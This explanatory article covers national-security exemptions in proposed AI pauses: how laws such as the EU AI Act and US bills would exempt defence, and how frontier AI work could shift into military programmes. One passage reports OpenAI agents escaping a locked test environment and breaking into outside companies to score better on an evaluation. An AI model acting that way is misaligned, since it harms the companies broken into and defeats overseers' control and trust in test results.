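# National-security exemptions in an AI pause and the movement of AI work into military programmes

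## What an AI pause is, and why exempting defence is disputed

An AI pause is a binding or agreed halt or slowdown in developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Under a national-security exemption, the pause binds companies but not armed forces or intelligence agencies, either because a provision excludes them or because the drafters never mention them. Supporters of an exemption fear that a rival state would keep developing AI while their own paused, and opponents fear that the work would continue in military programmes that few outsiders can see into or correct. No government has tried a pause with such an exemption, so much of the dispute rests on analogy and inference.

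The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them using computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from large clusters of specialised chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes compute as the most important ingredient in developing a frontier model. A common reason for wanting a pause is to let alignment research catch up. This research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

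Defence is hard to separate out because AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a commercial product, during the military operation Epic Fury. It did so through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence technology firm Palantir. Separate rules for civilian and military models may therefore apply to the same model.

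### Kinds of pause

A cap on training compute forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. It is attractive because it limits an input, and a very large training run needs chips that somebody must buy, house and power. Nobody can tell from the chips what the finished model is for. A cap therefore restrains a defence laboratory as much as a company, unless the drafters make an exception.

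A ban on superintelligence forbids a particular outcome, which is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Weaker systems stay lawful, including most of the AI that armed forces use today. But somebody must judge in advance which projects would produce superintelligence, and an exempt military laboratory would make that judgement about its own projects.

A compulsory wait between model generations requires a developer to let a fixed period pass between training a new model and using it to build the next one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted an experimental 14-day wait for its own models.

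Companies can also halt voluntarily. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons as securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improving its alignment. Such a halt needs no exemption because it binds nobody else, and a defence ministry that wants a stronger model can go to another supplier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

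### How defence entered the debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The phrase "all key actors" left it unclear whether defence ministries were included.

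Within weeks, on 19 April, Senator Mike Rounds asked three witnesses about the letter at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, and all three rejected a pause, Defense Daily reported. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, thought it "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, doubted that it was wise to give up an early American advantage. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity firm Shift5, called a pause impractical and expected adversaries to carry on while the United States gave up its leadership on ethics and norms.

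Matheny then added a qualification that later retellings of "the military said no" tend to omit. He was most worried about AI that helps develop cyber and biological weapons, and he thought an adversary would most likely get such a model by stealing it from the United States or building it with American technology. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to fix their own security. This runs against the usual argument for building faster, since doing so also arms rivals who can steal the results.

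At an intelligence conference in St Louis on 24 May, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, responded to calls for a six-month pause: "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, attributes this to fear of ceding the lead to China or Russia, and adds that the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects under way in early 2021, several of them connected with major weapons systems. Sherman also said the department could develop AI responsibly and in keeping with democratic values.

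These officials and executives opposed the pause itself, and none asked for an exemption. But Sherman's wording showed that the defence establishment did not expect to stop, so it would seek an exemption if a legislature imposed a pause despite their objections.

The 2023 proposal lapsed, and Amodei thinks it deserved to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 models were strong enough to study and, in some cases, to cause trouble. On 4 June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. According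 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, no frontier laboratory had previously called explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score better on an evaluation. OpenAI paused its model training in response. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not yet specify when those tools should be used. It does not mention armed forces either, though the signatories write that each country,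 like each company, is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The November sequel, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei does not call any of this a pause, and considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". But his speed limit is a pause in the broader sense that covers slowdowns, and it raises the same question of who has to obey it.

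In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed fears of catastrophe and said that the department needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way" (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). Two weeks later, the department's top AI officer responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The comparison with disarmament treats frontier AI as a weapon already, and so largely assumes an answer to the question of whether defence should be exempt.

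The White House took a similar position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of President Trump's 29 September meeting with technology executives as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although his administration had taken steps toward a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

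### The worry in four claims

The case against exempting defence is a chain of four claims:

1. A pause exempts defence, in its text or by omission.
2. Staff, compute, money and projects migrate from paused civilian work into the exempt programmes.
3. Fewer people outside those programmes can examine the work or correct it.
4. The work that remains becomes more dangerous, because it turns toward weapons, makes a coup easier or rests on poorer alignment research.

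The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, concludes that a European laboratory refusing a military use could therefore rely only on its contract. The Act is evidence that lawmakers habitually exempt defence from AI rules, but it regulates products and is not a pause, so it does not show whether they would exempt defence from a moratorium.

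There is less evidence about migration, because nobody has observed it under a pause. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, negotiations broke down in early 2026, and by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. This shows that the demand exists and that the department can redirect work within months. But a contract dispute caused the move, and a leading company kept its restrictions even though it lost military business, which is evidence against the idea that all paused laboratories would move into military work. The claim that a pause would push them to do so rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical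 analogy.

The claim that military AI work receives weaker oversight than commercial work is only partly supported. A congressional audit found that the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). After the department rebranded its main AI organisation, outside experts urged the organisation to resume publishing the kind of information its predecessor used to supply (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). These are real weaknesses, but they don't establish that military oversight is weaker than oversight of commercial laboratories, much of which is voluntary.

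The claim that the remaining work would grow more dangerous rests, for now, almost entirely on argument rather than evidence. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a typical argument that AI could give a few people great power while bypassing democratic oversight, and that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. The mechanism makes sense and the premise about soldiers is reasonable, but no such army exists to test the argument. One could also draw the opposite conclusion from Matheny's testimony, by supposing that a guarded military site would lose fewer models to theft than a company does.

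Each claim depends on the ones before it, so a reader who gives every claim a probability of 80%, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41%. This may slightly understate the probability of the conclusion, which can hold without much migration. If civilian laboratories stop and an exempt programme continues with the people and chips it already has, it will in time hold the most capable models in the country, and the concerns about oversight and danger will still apply.

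### The rival that does not stop

The best reason for exempting defence is the one Sherman gave, that another state may not stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states would both rather see everybody halt than everybody race. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gains a lead if the other halts and avoids falling behind if the other races, so both race. A government can prevent this among its own companies by binding all of them at once, but nobody can bind all governments. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, doubts that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would trust one another enough to stop, or would open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. It adds that complying states could not enforce a pause on a large power even if they caught it cheating.

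The stakes are also different for states. A company that waits while a competitor cheats loses customers, whereas a state may face an adversary with cyber weapons it cannot stop. An exemption then looks like insurance, since the country gets the benefits of a slower civilian industry and keeps a military programme in case the rival breaks the pause.

Exempting defence as insurance is a problem because the rival can see the exemption. If American military laboratories go on developing frontier models, the Chinese government has little reason to think that the United States has paused, and its generals can make every argument Sherman made. The argument for the exemption also tends to support more than an exemption. Sherman and Lospinoso used it against any pause at all, which is the more consistent position for dual-use models. If falling behind in general-purpose AI is intolerable for the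 armed forces, it is hard to see why halting the companies that supply them would be acceptable.

The case for exempting defence depends largely on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the pausing country is. Amodei shares the fear of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, but still wants to slow down. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the reply in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A country six months ahead of a rival that never slows would still be ahead after one 90-day wait, but would lose its whole lead after two. Because the proposed wait recurs with each generation, the plan relies on export controls or something like them to slow the rival meanwhile. A ban on superintelligence with no end date would outlast any lead, so the demand for a military programme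 in reserve is hardest to answer in that case.

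## How national-security exemptions are written

A legislature that wants to keep a military programme in reserve has to define what the pause exempts. That definition determines whether only a few government laboratories may continue development or much of the industry may do so under defence contracts. Existing AI laws and bills contain most of the wording that drafters would use. But hardly any of them would stop development, so the same wording can have quite different effects in a pause.

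### Five ways to leave defence out

An exemption by actor names the bodies it exempts, such as the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It covers private contractors only if it extends to work on those bodies' behalf. A company could then train a frontier model for an agency during the pause, but would have to stop when the contract ended. The exemption's scope also depends on which bodies it names. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence AI, defines the "national security enterprise" as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that work with national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". A pause that used this definition would exempt the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and arguably the Treasury, which enforces sanctions.

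An exemption based on purpose covers defence work, whoever does it. Contractors benefit as much as the army, and a company without a contract may also qualify if it is building something to sell to the military. Such a company could keep its researchers employed and its chips running throughout the pause. The purpose is hard to prove because nobody can tell from the chips what the work is for, so a regulator has to rely on paperwork and stated intentions.

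American nuclear law has an exemption by facility. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs no civilian licence to build or run a facility under contract with the government's nuclear agency and for its account. Private contractors can therefore run the weapons laboratories outside the system that licenses commercial reactors. An AI version would list approved data centres. A contractor could train anything inside them, including a model with obvious commercial value, but could not train anything outside them. Inspectors can check compliance with such a rule more easily than with one based on purpose, because buildings and chips mostly stay where they are. But the rule does not control what staff learn there and take back to civilian work.

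Under an executive waiver, the law applies to everyone, but an official can exempt particular projects. Those exempted may include contractors, who can then do whatever the waiver permits. The main US law on hazardous waste lets the president exempt a federal facility for up to a year when the country's "paramount interest" requires it. The one-year limit does little to restrict an exemption if presidents keep renewing it, as they did for the Air Force's secret site near Groom Lake in Nevada.

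The US government has already granted something close to a waiver for frontier models. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to share them with foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Two weeks later Commerce exempted access to Mythos 5 for about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Although the episode lasted under three weeks and concerned access to finished models rather than training, the government relaxed the restriction for its own agencies and selected companies first.

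Drafters can also exempt defence unintentionally, by regulating persons, companies or commerce without mentioning the government. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) and held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could ask the patent office to review a patent. A pause that bound "any person" might therefore not apply to a Pentagon laboratory. It would still apply to contractors, because they are persons and a government contract does not ordinarily suspend a federal statute. Armed forces that buy most of their AI from companies would therefore gain much less from such an omission than from an exemption based on purpose.

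### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's defence exemption depends on the purpose an AI system serves. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to a particular use, so a system that is exempt at an air base can still be regulated in a hospital.

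The word "exclusively" mainly affects suppliers that sell to both military and civilian customers, and barely restricts the armed forces. Under Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the Act, a supplier must comply if it markets a system for both defence and a civilian purpose. The armed forces that buy the system can still use it for defence without being subject to the Act. They can do the same with a product designed for civilians, whether or not they modify it. The recital's opening sentence, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, omits "exclusively", but a recital cannot widen an exemption set out in an article.

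Both texts apply the exemption regardless of the type of body, and the recital expressly mentions public and private ones. If the exemption had covered only public bodies, a ministry could have built a targeting system without complying with the Act, but a company building the same system for it would have had to comply. As drafted, the Act also exempts the company, as long as the system serves no other purpose.

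If somebody later uses an exempt system for another purpose, even temporarily, that use falls under the Act. The recital's examples include civilian and humanitarian purposes, law enforcement and public security. The body that puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies. A police force that borrowed an army's exempt face-recognition system for a weekend would therefore have to make sure that it complied with the Act.

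This works acceptably in a law about products, since most of the harm it addresses begins when people use the product. A pause has to take effect before training starts, but the AI Act mostly does not regulate research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, so its rule on civilian use would apply to an exempt frontier model only after it had been trained. The wording also leaves a gap, because Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems", while the Act regulates general-purpose "models" in a separate chapter, and the article does not specify how to treat a bare model that a company trains only for defence.

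Slovenia, which chaired the EU governments' negotiations in the second half of 2021, proposed a compromise text of the Act that excluded military AI. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-liberties organisation, objected that the justification for this exclusion left basic questions open. ECNL (2022) asked whether the Act would cover systems that private firms develop on their own initiative, without public procurement, to sell to member states exclusively for military purposes. It also asked whether "military" activities included those that need no lethal force, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention.

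The final text bases the exemption on a system's purpose, so a start-up that builds a military system without a procurement contract is as exempt as one that a ministry has hired. The text is less clear on lethal force. Article 2(3) does not mention force, and the recital refers to the treaty chapter on common defence policy, which lists peacekeeping and conflict prevention among its missions. That chapter also lists humanitarian and rescue tasks, but the recital treats humanitarian purposes as outside the exemption. An army that uses AI to direct flood relief could therefore find support for being either inside or outside the exemption.

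The governments replied to such criticism that defence is a national competence. Recital 24 adopts this position, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. It adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. This is a good reason for the EU not to regulate military AI, but it does not show that anyone else does. A member state that wanted limits on its own military AI would have to write them itself.

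The reply is weaker for private companies. In the 2020 *Privacy International* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not take an order to telecoms companies outside EU law merely by invoking national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, applies its exemption "regardless of the type of entity", which includes private companies. A contributor to the constitutional-law forum Verfassungsblog notes that negotiators settled Article 2(3) in the final stage of the talks, and that a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with the case law. The contributor also expects difficulty in distinguishing national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. Counter-terrorism policing, for example, could plausibly count as either.

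### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence entirely. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but on the understanding that it acts consistently with international law, including its human-rights obligations, and respects its democratic institutions.

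The exemption for intelligence agencies therefore has conditions, while the one for armies has none. A private contractor working on behalf of a public authority gets the same exemption as that authority, because the convention treats the two together. For other private activity, each state chooses how to meet its obligations.

The convention's defence exemption is much broader than the AI Act's because it covers "matters relating to" defence, not just what is "exclusively" for defence. A general-purpose model that an army has adopted arguably qualifies even if millions of civilians also use it. In a pause, the convention's wording could exempt most frontier developers, several of which already supply armed forces.

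### Two presidential documents

The US executive branch has set no general limit on training frontier models, so there has been no limit to exempt defence from. The closest it has come is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework, which the administration has not published. A developer could use the framework to learn whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns after classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

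The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. It does not mention models that the armed forces train themselves or through contractors, but this omission does not exempt anyone because participation is voluntary.

Memorandum 11, from the same month, concerns the government's own use of AI, and its policy is to accelerate. The White House tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to national-security staff "without delay". They are to adapt commercial products where they can, and may develop their own AI where security or the mission rules a commercial product out. The memorandum also calls for:

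- a roadmap, within 90 days, for adequate computing, which should include new high-security AI facilities and a test range;
- faster procurement of the newest models from several vendors, with revised processes within 120 days;
- a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who can help when needed;
- a classified annex on sensitive issues.

It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

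The memorandum applies only where consistent with the law, so it could not override a statute. If Congress passed a pause that named defence, the agencies would have to stop. If the pause did not mention government, they would still be under presidential orders to speed up, with a mandate for new facilities and in-house development. They would then be exempt in practice, even if Congress had left government out by mistake.

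Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system on which personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may waive this for up to a year, but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. A company could stop training new models without disabling an old one, but withdrawing a deployed model on safety grounds might count as disabling it, and a company that did so repeatedly could lose its government work.

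### The American bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Most of the bill concerns reports and audits, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose something like a pause on a single developer. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it.

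The bill has no exemption for military or classified development. It covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it applies to defence contractors that meet this definition.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as does California's frontier AI law, SB 53. This narrows what counts as a risk but does not exempt any developer from the bill's duties. For example, the Commerce Department could suspend a model because it was about to escape its developer's control, but not because the Pentagon might lawfully use it in a cyberattack. The bill also allows a developer that supplies a model under national-security confidentiality to delay its public report until it first deploys the model without such restrictions,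 provided that it sends the report to the Commerce Department no later than the confidential deployment.

The bill does not mention the Pentagon's own laboratories. It leaves "entity" undefined, and its heavier duties depend on gross revenue as well as spending on AI, a test that suits businesses. A court might well decide that a government laboratory does not operate in commerce. The bill therefore binds contractors but probably not the government's own development.

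Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to Mills, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills does not mention an exemption for classified work or a duty on government laboratories, though the bill may contain either. If the access requirement applies only before a planned release, it may have little effect on a model that never leaves an agency. The NSA, which would do the testing, is itself part of the Department of War.

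Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez propose to halt the construction of new AI data centres. A rule of this kind restricts sites whatever their purpose, so it would stop a defence contractor's new building unless its definitions excluded federal or military sites. Any argument for an exemption would have to rest on those definitions, not on the bill's civilian subject. The definitions matter in practice because Memorandum 11 calls for new high-security computing facilities. Civilian and military developers could still train AI models in existing centres in any case.

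In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard does not establish whether the draft covers models trained under classified contracts, so it is not a basis for calling defence either bound or exempt.

### One model under two rules

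Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations under a defence contract. It delivers the model to the armed forces after a year and starts selling it to banks and hospitals six months later.

Under the EU AI Act, the company has no duties during the year of training, because the Act doesn't regulate most development and the model's only purpose so far is defence. Delivery changes little, since the armed forces use the system only for defence. The first sale to a bank brings the company under the Act. Training the model took well over 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk, so the company has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The armed forces' own use stays exempt. If the company had marketed the model to banks from the start, the model's purpose would never have been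 exclusively defence. The company therefore has a reason to call the model purely military until the work is finished, and the regulator has little power to test that description during training.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to the same company as soon as it began the training run, provided that supplying the Pentagon counts as commerce, which it almost certainly would. If the company is large enough, it would have to publish a risk framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, even while the armed forces are its only customer. When it delivers the model to them, it could withhold its public report, but the department would get a copy. It would have to publish the report once it sells the model to banks. At any point in the eighteen months, the department could suspend the work over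 an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that risk came from lawful federal activity.

A pause that used the European wording would let the company train its model and restrict it only at the first civilian sale, after its competitors had been idle for a year and a half. A pause that used the American bill's definition of a developer would stop the training run on the first day, unless Congress added an exemption for defence contracts, which the bill lacks.

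## How AI work could move into military programmes

A company that may lawfully train a frontier model for the armed forces during a pause still needs a customer with money, a secure place to work, and staff who are able and willing to do the work. How easily companies can get these will determine how much work moves. It could move through new contracts, the relabelling of existing work as military, leased data centres, staff transfers, or compulsion, and a single project could use several of these. Governments and laboratories already use most of them for other reasons.

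### New contracts for existing laboratories

Most of the leading laboratories already sell to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 31 August 2026, it added the xAI and OpenAI chatbots to a portal that already offered Google's, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Company policies also restrict military work less than they used to. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group report.

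A laboratory with an existing contract can usually extend it faster than a newcomer can win one. A legislature would also probably debate a pause for months, so a laboratory would have time to sign a development contract before the vote.

The main limit is money, especially which budget it comes from. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the armed forces buy most of their command software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" but nothing specifically for the AI software that the president's directives call for. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells such software and would benefit from more funding, though the figures come from public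 budget documents. The shortage affects subscriptions to finished tools more than the training of new models, which the Pentagon would probably pay for from its research or infrastructure budgets.

### Relabelling general research

A laboratory may be able to present its research as defence work without changing it. A general-purpose model that plans, writes code and finds software flaws has obvious military uses, so the description would be accurate. Relabelling is easiest under an exemption based on purpose, because such an exemption does not require a military customer.

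In 1969 the US Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research that lacked a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. The Pentagon dropped only a small fraction of its projects, and many scientists, including some in computing, learned to describe their work in military terms. An AI pause with a national-security exemption would also judge projects by their purpose, which gives people the same reason to rewrite their descriptions, although a pause might draw general research into the defence budget, whereas Congress wanted to push it out.

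If the exemption covers only exclusively military work, a laboratory that relabels its work as military can't sell the model to civilians until the pause ends, and has to pay for training without commercial revenue. This makes relabelling unattractive in a long pause, but it could be very attractive in a pause of about a year with a known end date, because the laboratory would have a head start when the pause ended. Drafters who keep a pause short to limit its economic damage therefore make relabelling more attractive.

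An exemption that requires a contract is harder to exploit, because some agency has to sponsor the work. But outsiders may be unable to check what the agency has sponsored. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a $2.4 billion request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and gives no public details beyond an aim to accelerate "disruptive capabilities". The money could pay for a weapon, a general-purpose model or both.

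### Leasing idle data centres

A pause on training would leave some very expensive chips without their intended use. Their owners would still have debts and electricity contracts to pay, so they would welcome a government that wanted to rent the chips.

The Pentagon wants far more computing power and would prefer to own much of it. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the AI Arsenal initiative, a $29.5 billion plan to build hardened data centres at several sites and fill them with graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. The sites would meet the security standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The department's budget overview also mentions a "strategic training core" and contractor-owned, contractor-operated facilities. A commercial data centre could become one of these contractor facilities and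 keep the same owner.

Most commercial data centres do not meet that security standard, and upgrading them takes time. But a contractor could train a model on unclassified data in an ordinary commercial building, then move it to a secure site and tune it on secret material. The standard would therefore slow the use of a model more than its initial training.

A pause that stopped only the training of new frontier models would also free fewer chips than it might seem, because companies would keep running existing models for customers and could switch many of their training chips to that work. The Pentagon would then have to outbid them for those chips. If the pause also stopped companies from running their strongest models, far more chips would fall idle and the price of renting them would drop.

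*Pausing AI development might go wrong*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that governments can detect large-scale training by tracking chip sales, because a frontier cluster needs huge amounts of energy and custom buildings. This is a reasonable answer to illegal training, but it does little to limit the armed forces' leasing of data centres under an exemption, because a regulator could know which data centre they had rented and still have no power to stop them using it.

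### Moving staff to cleared projects

Researchers know things that a laboratory never writes down, such as why a training run failed and how somebody fixed it. An exempt programme could gain a lot by hiring fairly few people whose civilian projects had stopped. The Belfer Center notes that the US Army has already appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a reserve unit called Detachment 201. The reserve of specialists planned in Memorandum 11 could bring in more. A defence contractor can also pay far more than the civil service.

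Security clearances are the most obvious obstacle to moving AI work into military programmes. With narrow exceptions, the United States grants them only to citizens, and the background investigation often takes months. Many researchers at American AI laboratories are foreign nationals, who could work only on the unclassified parts of a military project.

Some people would also refuse to do military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir later took over the project, so the work continued. Refusals could affect the safety of an exempt programme if the researchers who worry most about AI are the ones who stay away.

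The Pentagon may not be ready to manage a sudden influx of AI work. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled at its main AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a September 2026 order from President Trump. The department would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. A programme run mainly by a contractor would depend less on the Super Intelligence Office.

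All of these limits depend on people doing the research. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude writes most of its code, which suggests that people are doing a smaller share of the work. If a few engineers with security clearances can direct many AI agents, an exempt programme could grow quickly without hiring many of the researchers left idle by the pause.

### Compulsion under emergency powers

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before its other orders, whereas the other channels need the company's consent. The Act also protects a company from damages and penalties for what it does to comply. A laboratory that trained a model under such an order could argue that this protection covered a breach of the pause, though a court might well disagree if Congress had clearly meant the pause to take precedence.

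The priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to make researchers stay in their jobs. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. A laboratory that sells access to its models would find it hard to refuse an order for more access, but could plausibly refuse to develop a new military model. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

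The government often uses the Act to pay companies rather than command them. The Department of War is requesting $23.6 billion for purchases under the Act. The money would fund loans, purchase commitments and similar incentives to expand production of goods such as missiles, batteries and microelectronics.

China has broader powers over its companies. Its laws compel them to cooperate with the security services on request, according to the Belfer Center, and its policy of "military-civil fusion" links the civilian AI industry to the armed forces. Other countries would find it hard to trust a Chinese pause that bound only companies, because the state could make those companies continue the work for the military.

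### How much work defence could pay for

Private investment in AI infrastructure is many times larger than military spending on AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to their latest guidance (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times the 2024 level. The total includes some spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but it excludes all other companies and all research salaries.

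Military figures are harder to compare because governments rarely say what they count as AI. The Belfer Center gives a worldwide estimate of $9.2 billion for 2023, double the year before, and a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. In October 2025 Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. That would be around $10 billion a year.

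The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would raise that several times over.

| Spending | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance | Fitzgerald |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $46.0 billion | Requested | Department of War |
| Pentagon AI-enabled deterrence and priority AI projects, fiscal 2027 | $2.9 billion | Requested | Department of War |
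| Pentagon drones and defences against them, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested | Department of War |
| Military AI worldwide, 2023 | $9.2 billion | Estimate | Belfer Center |

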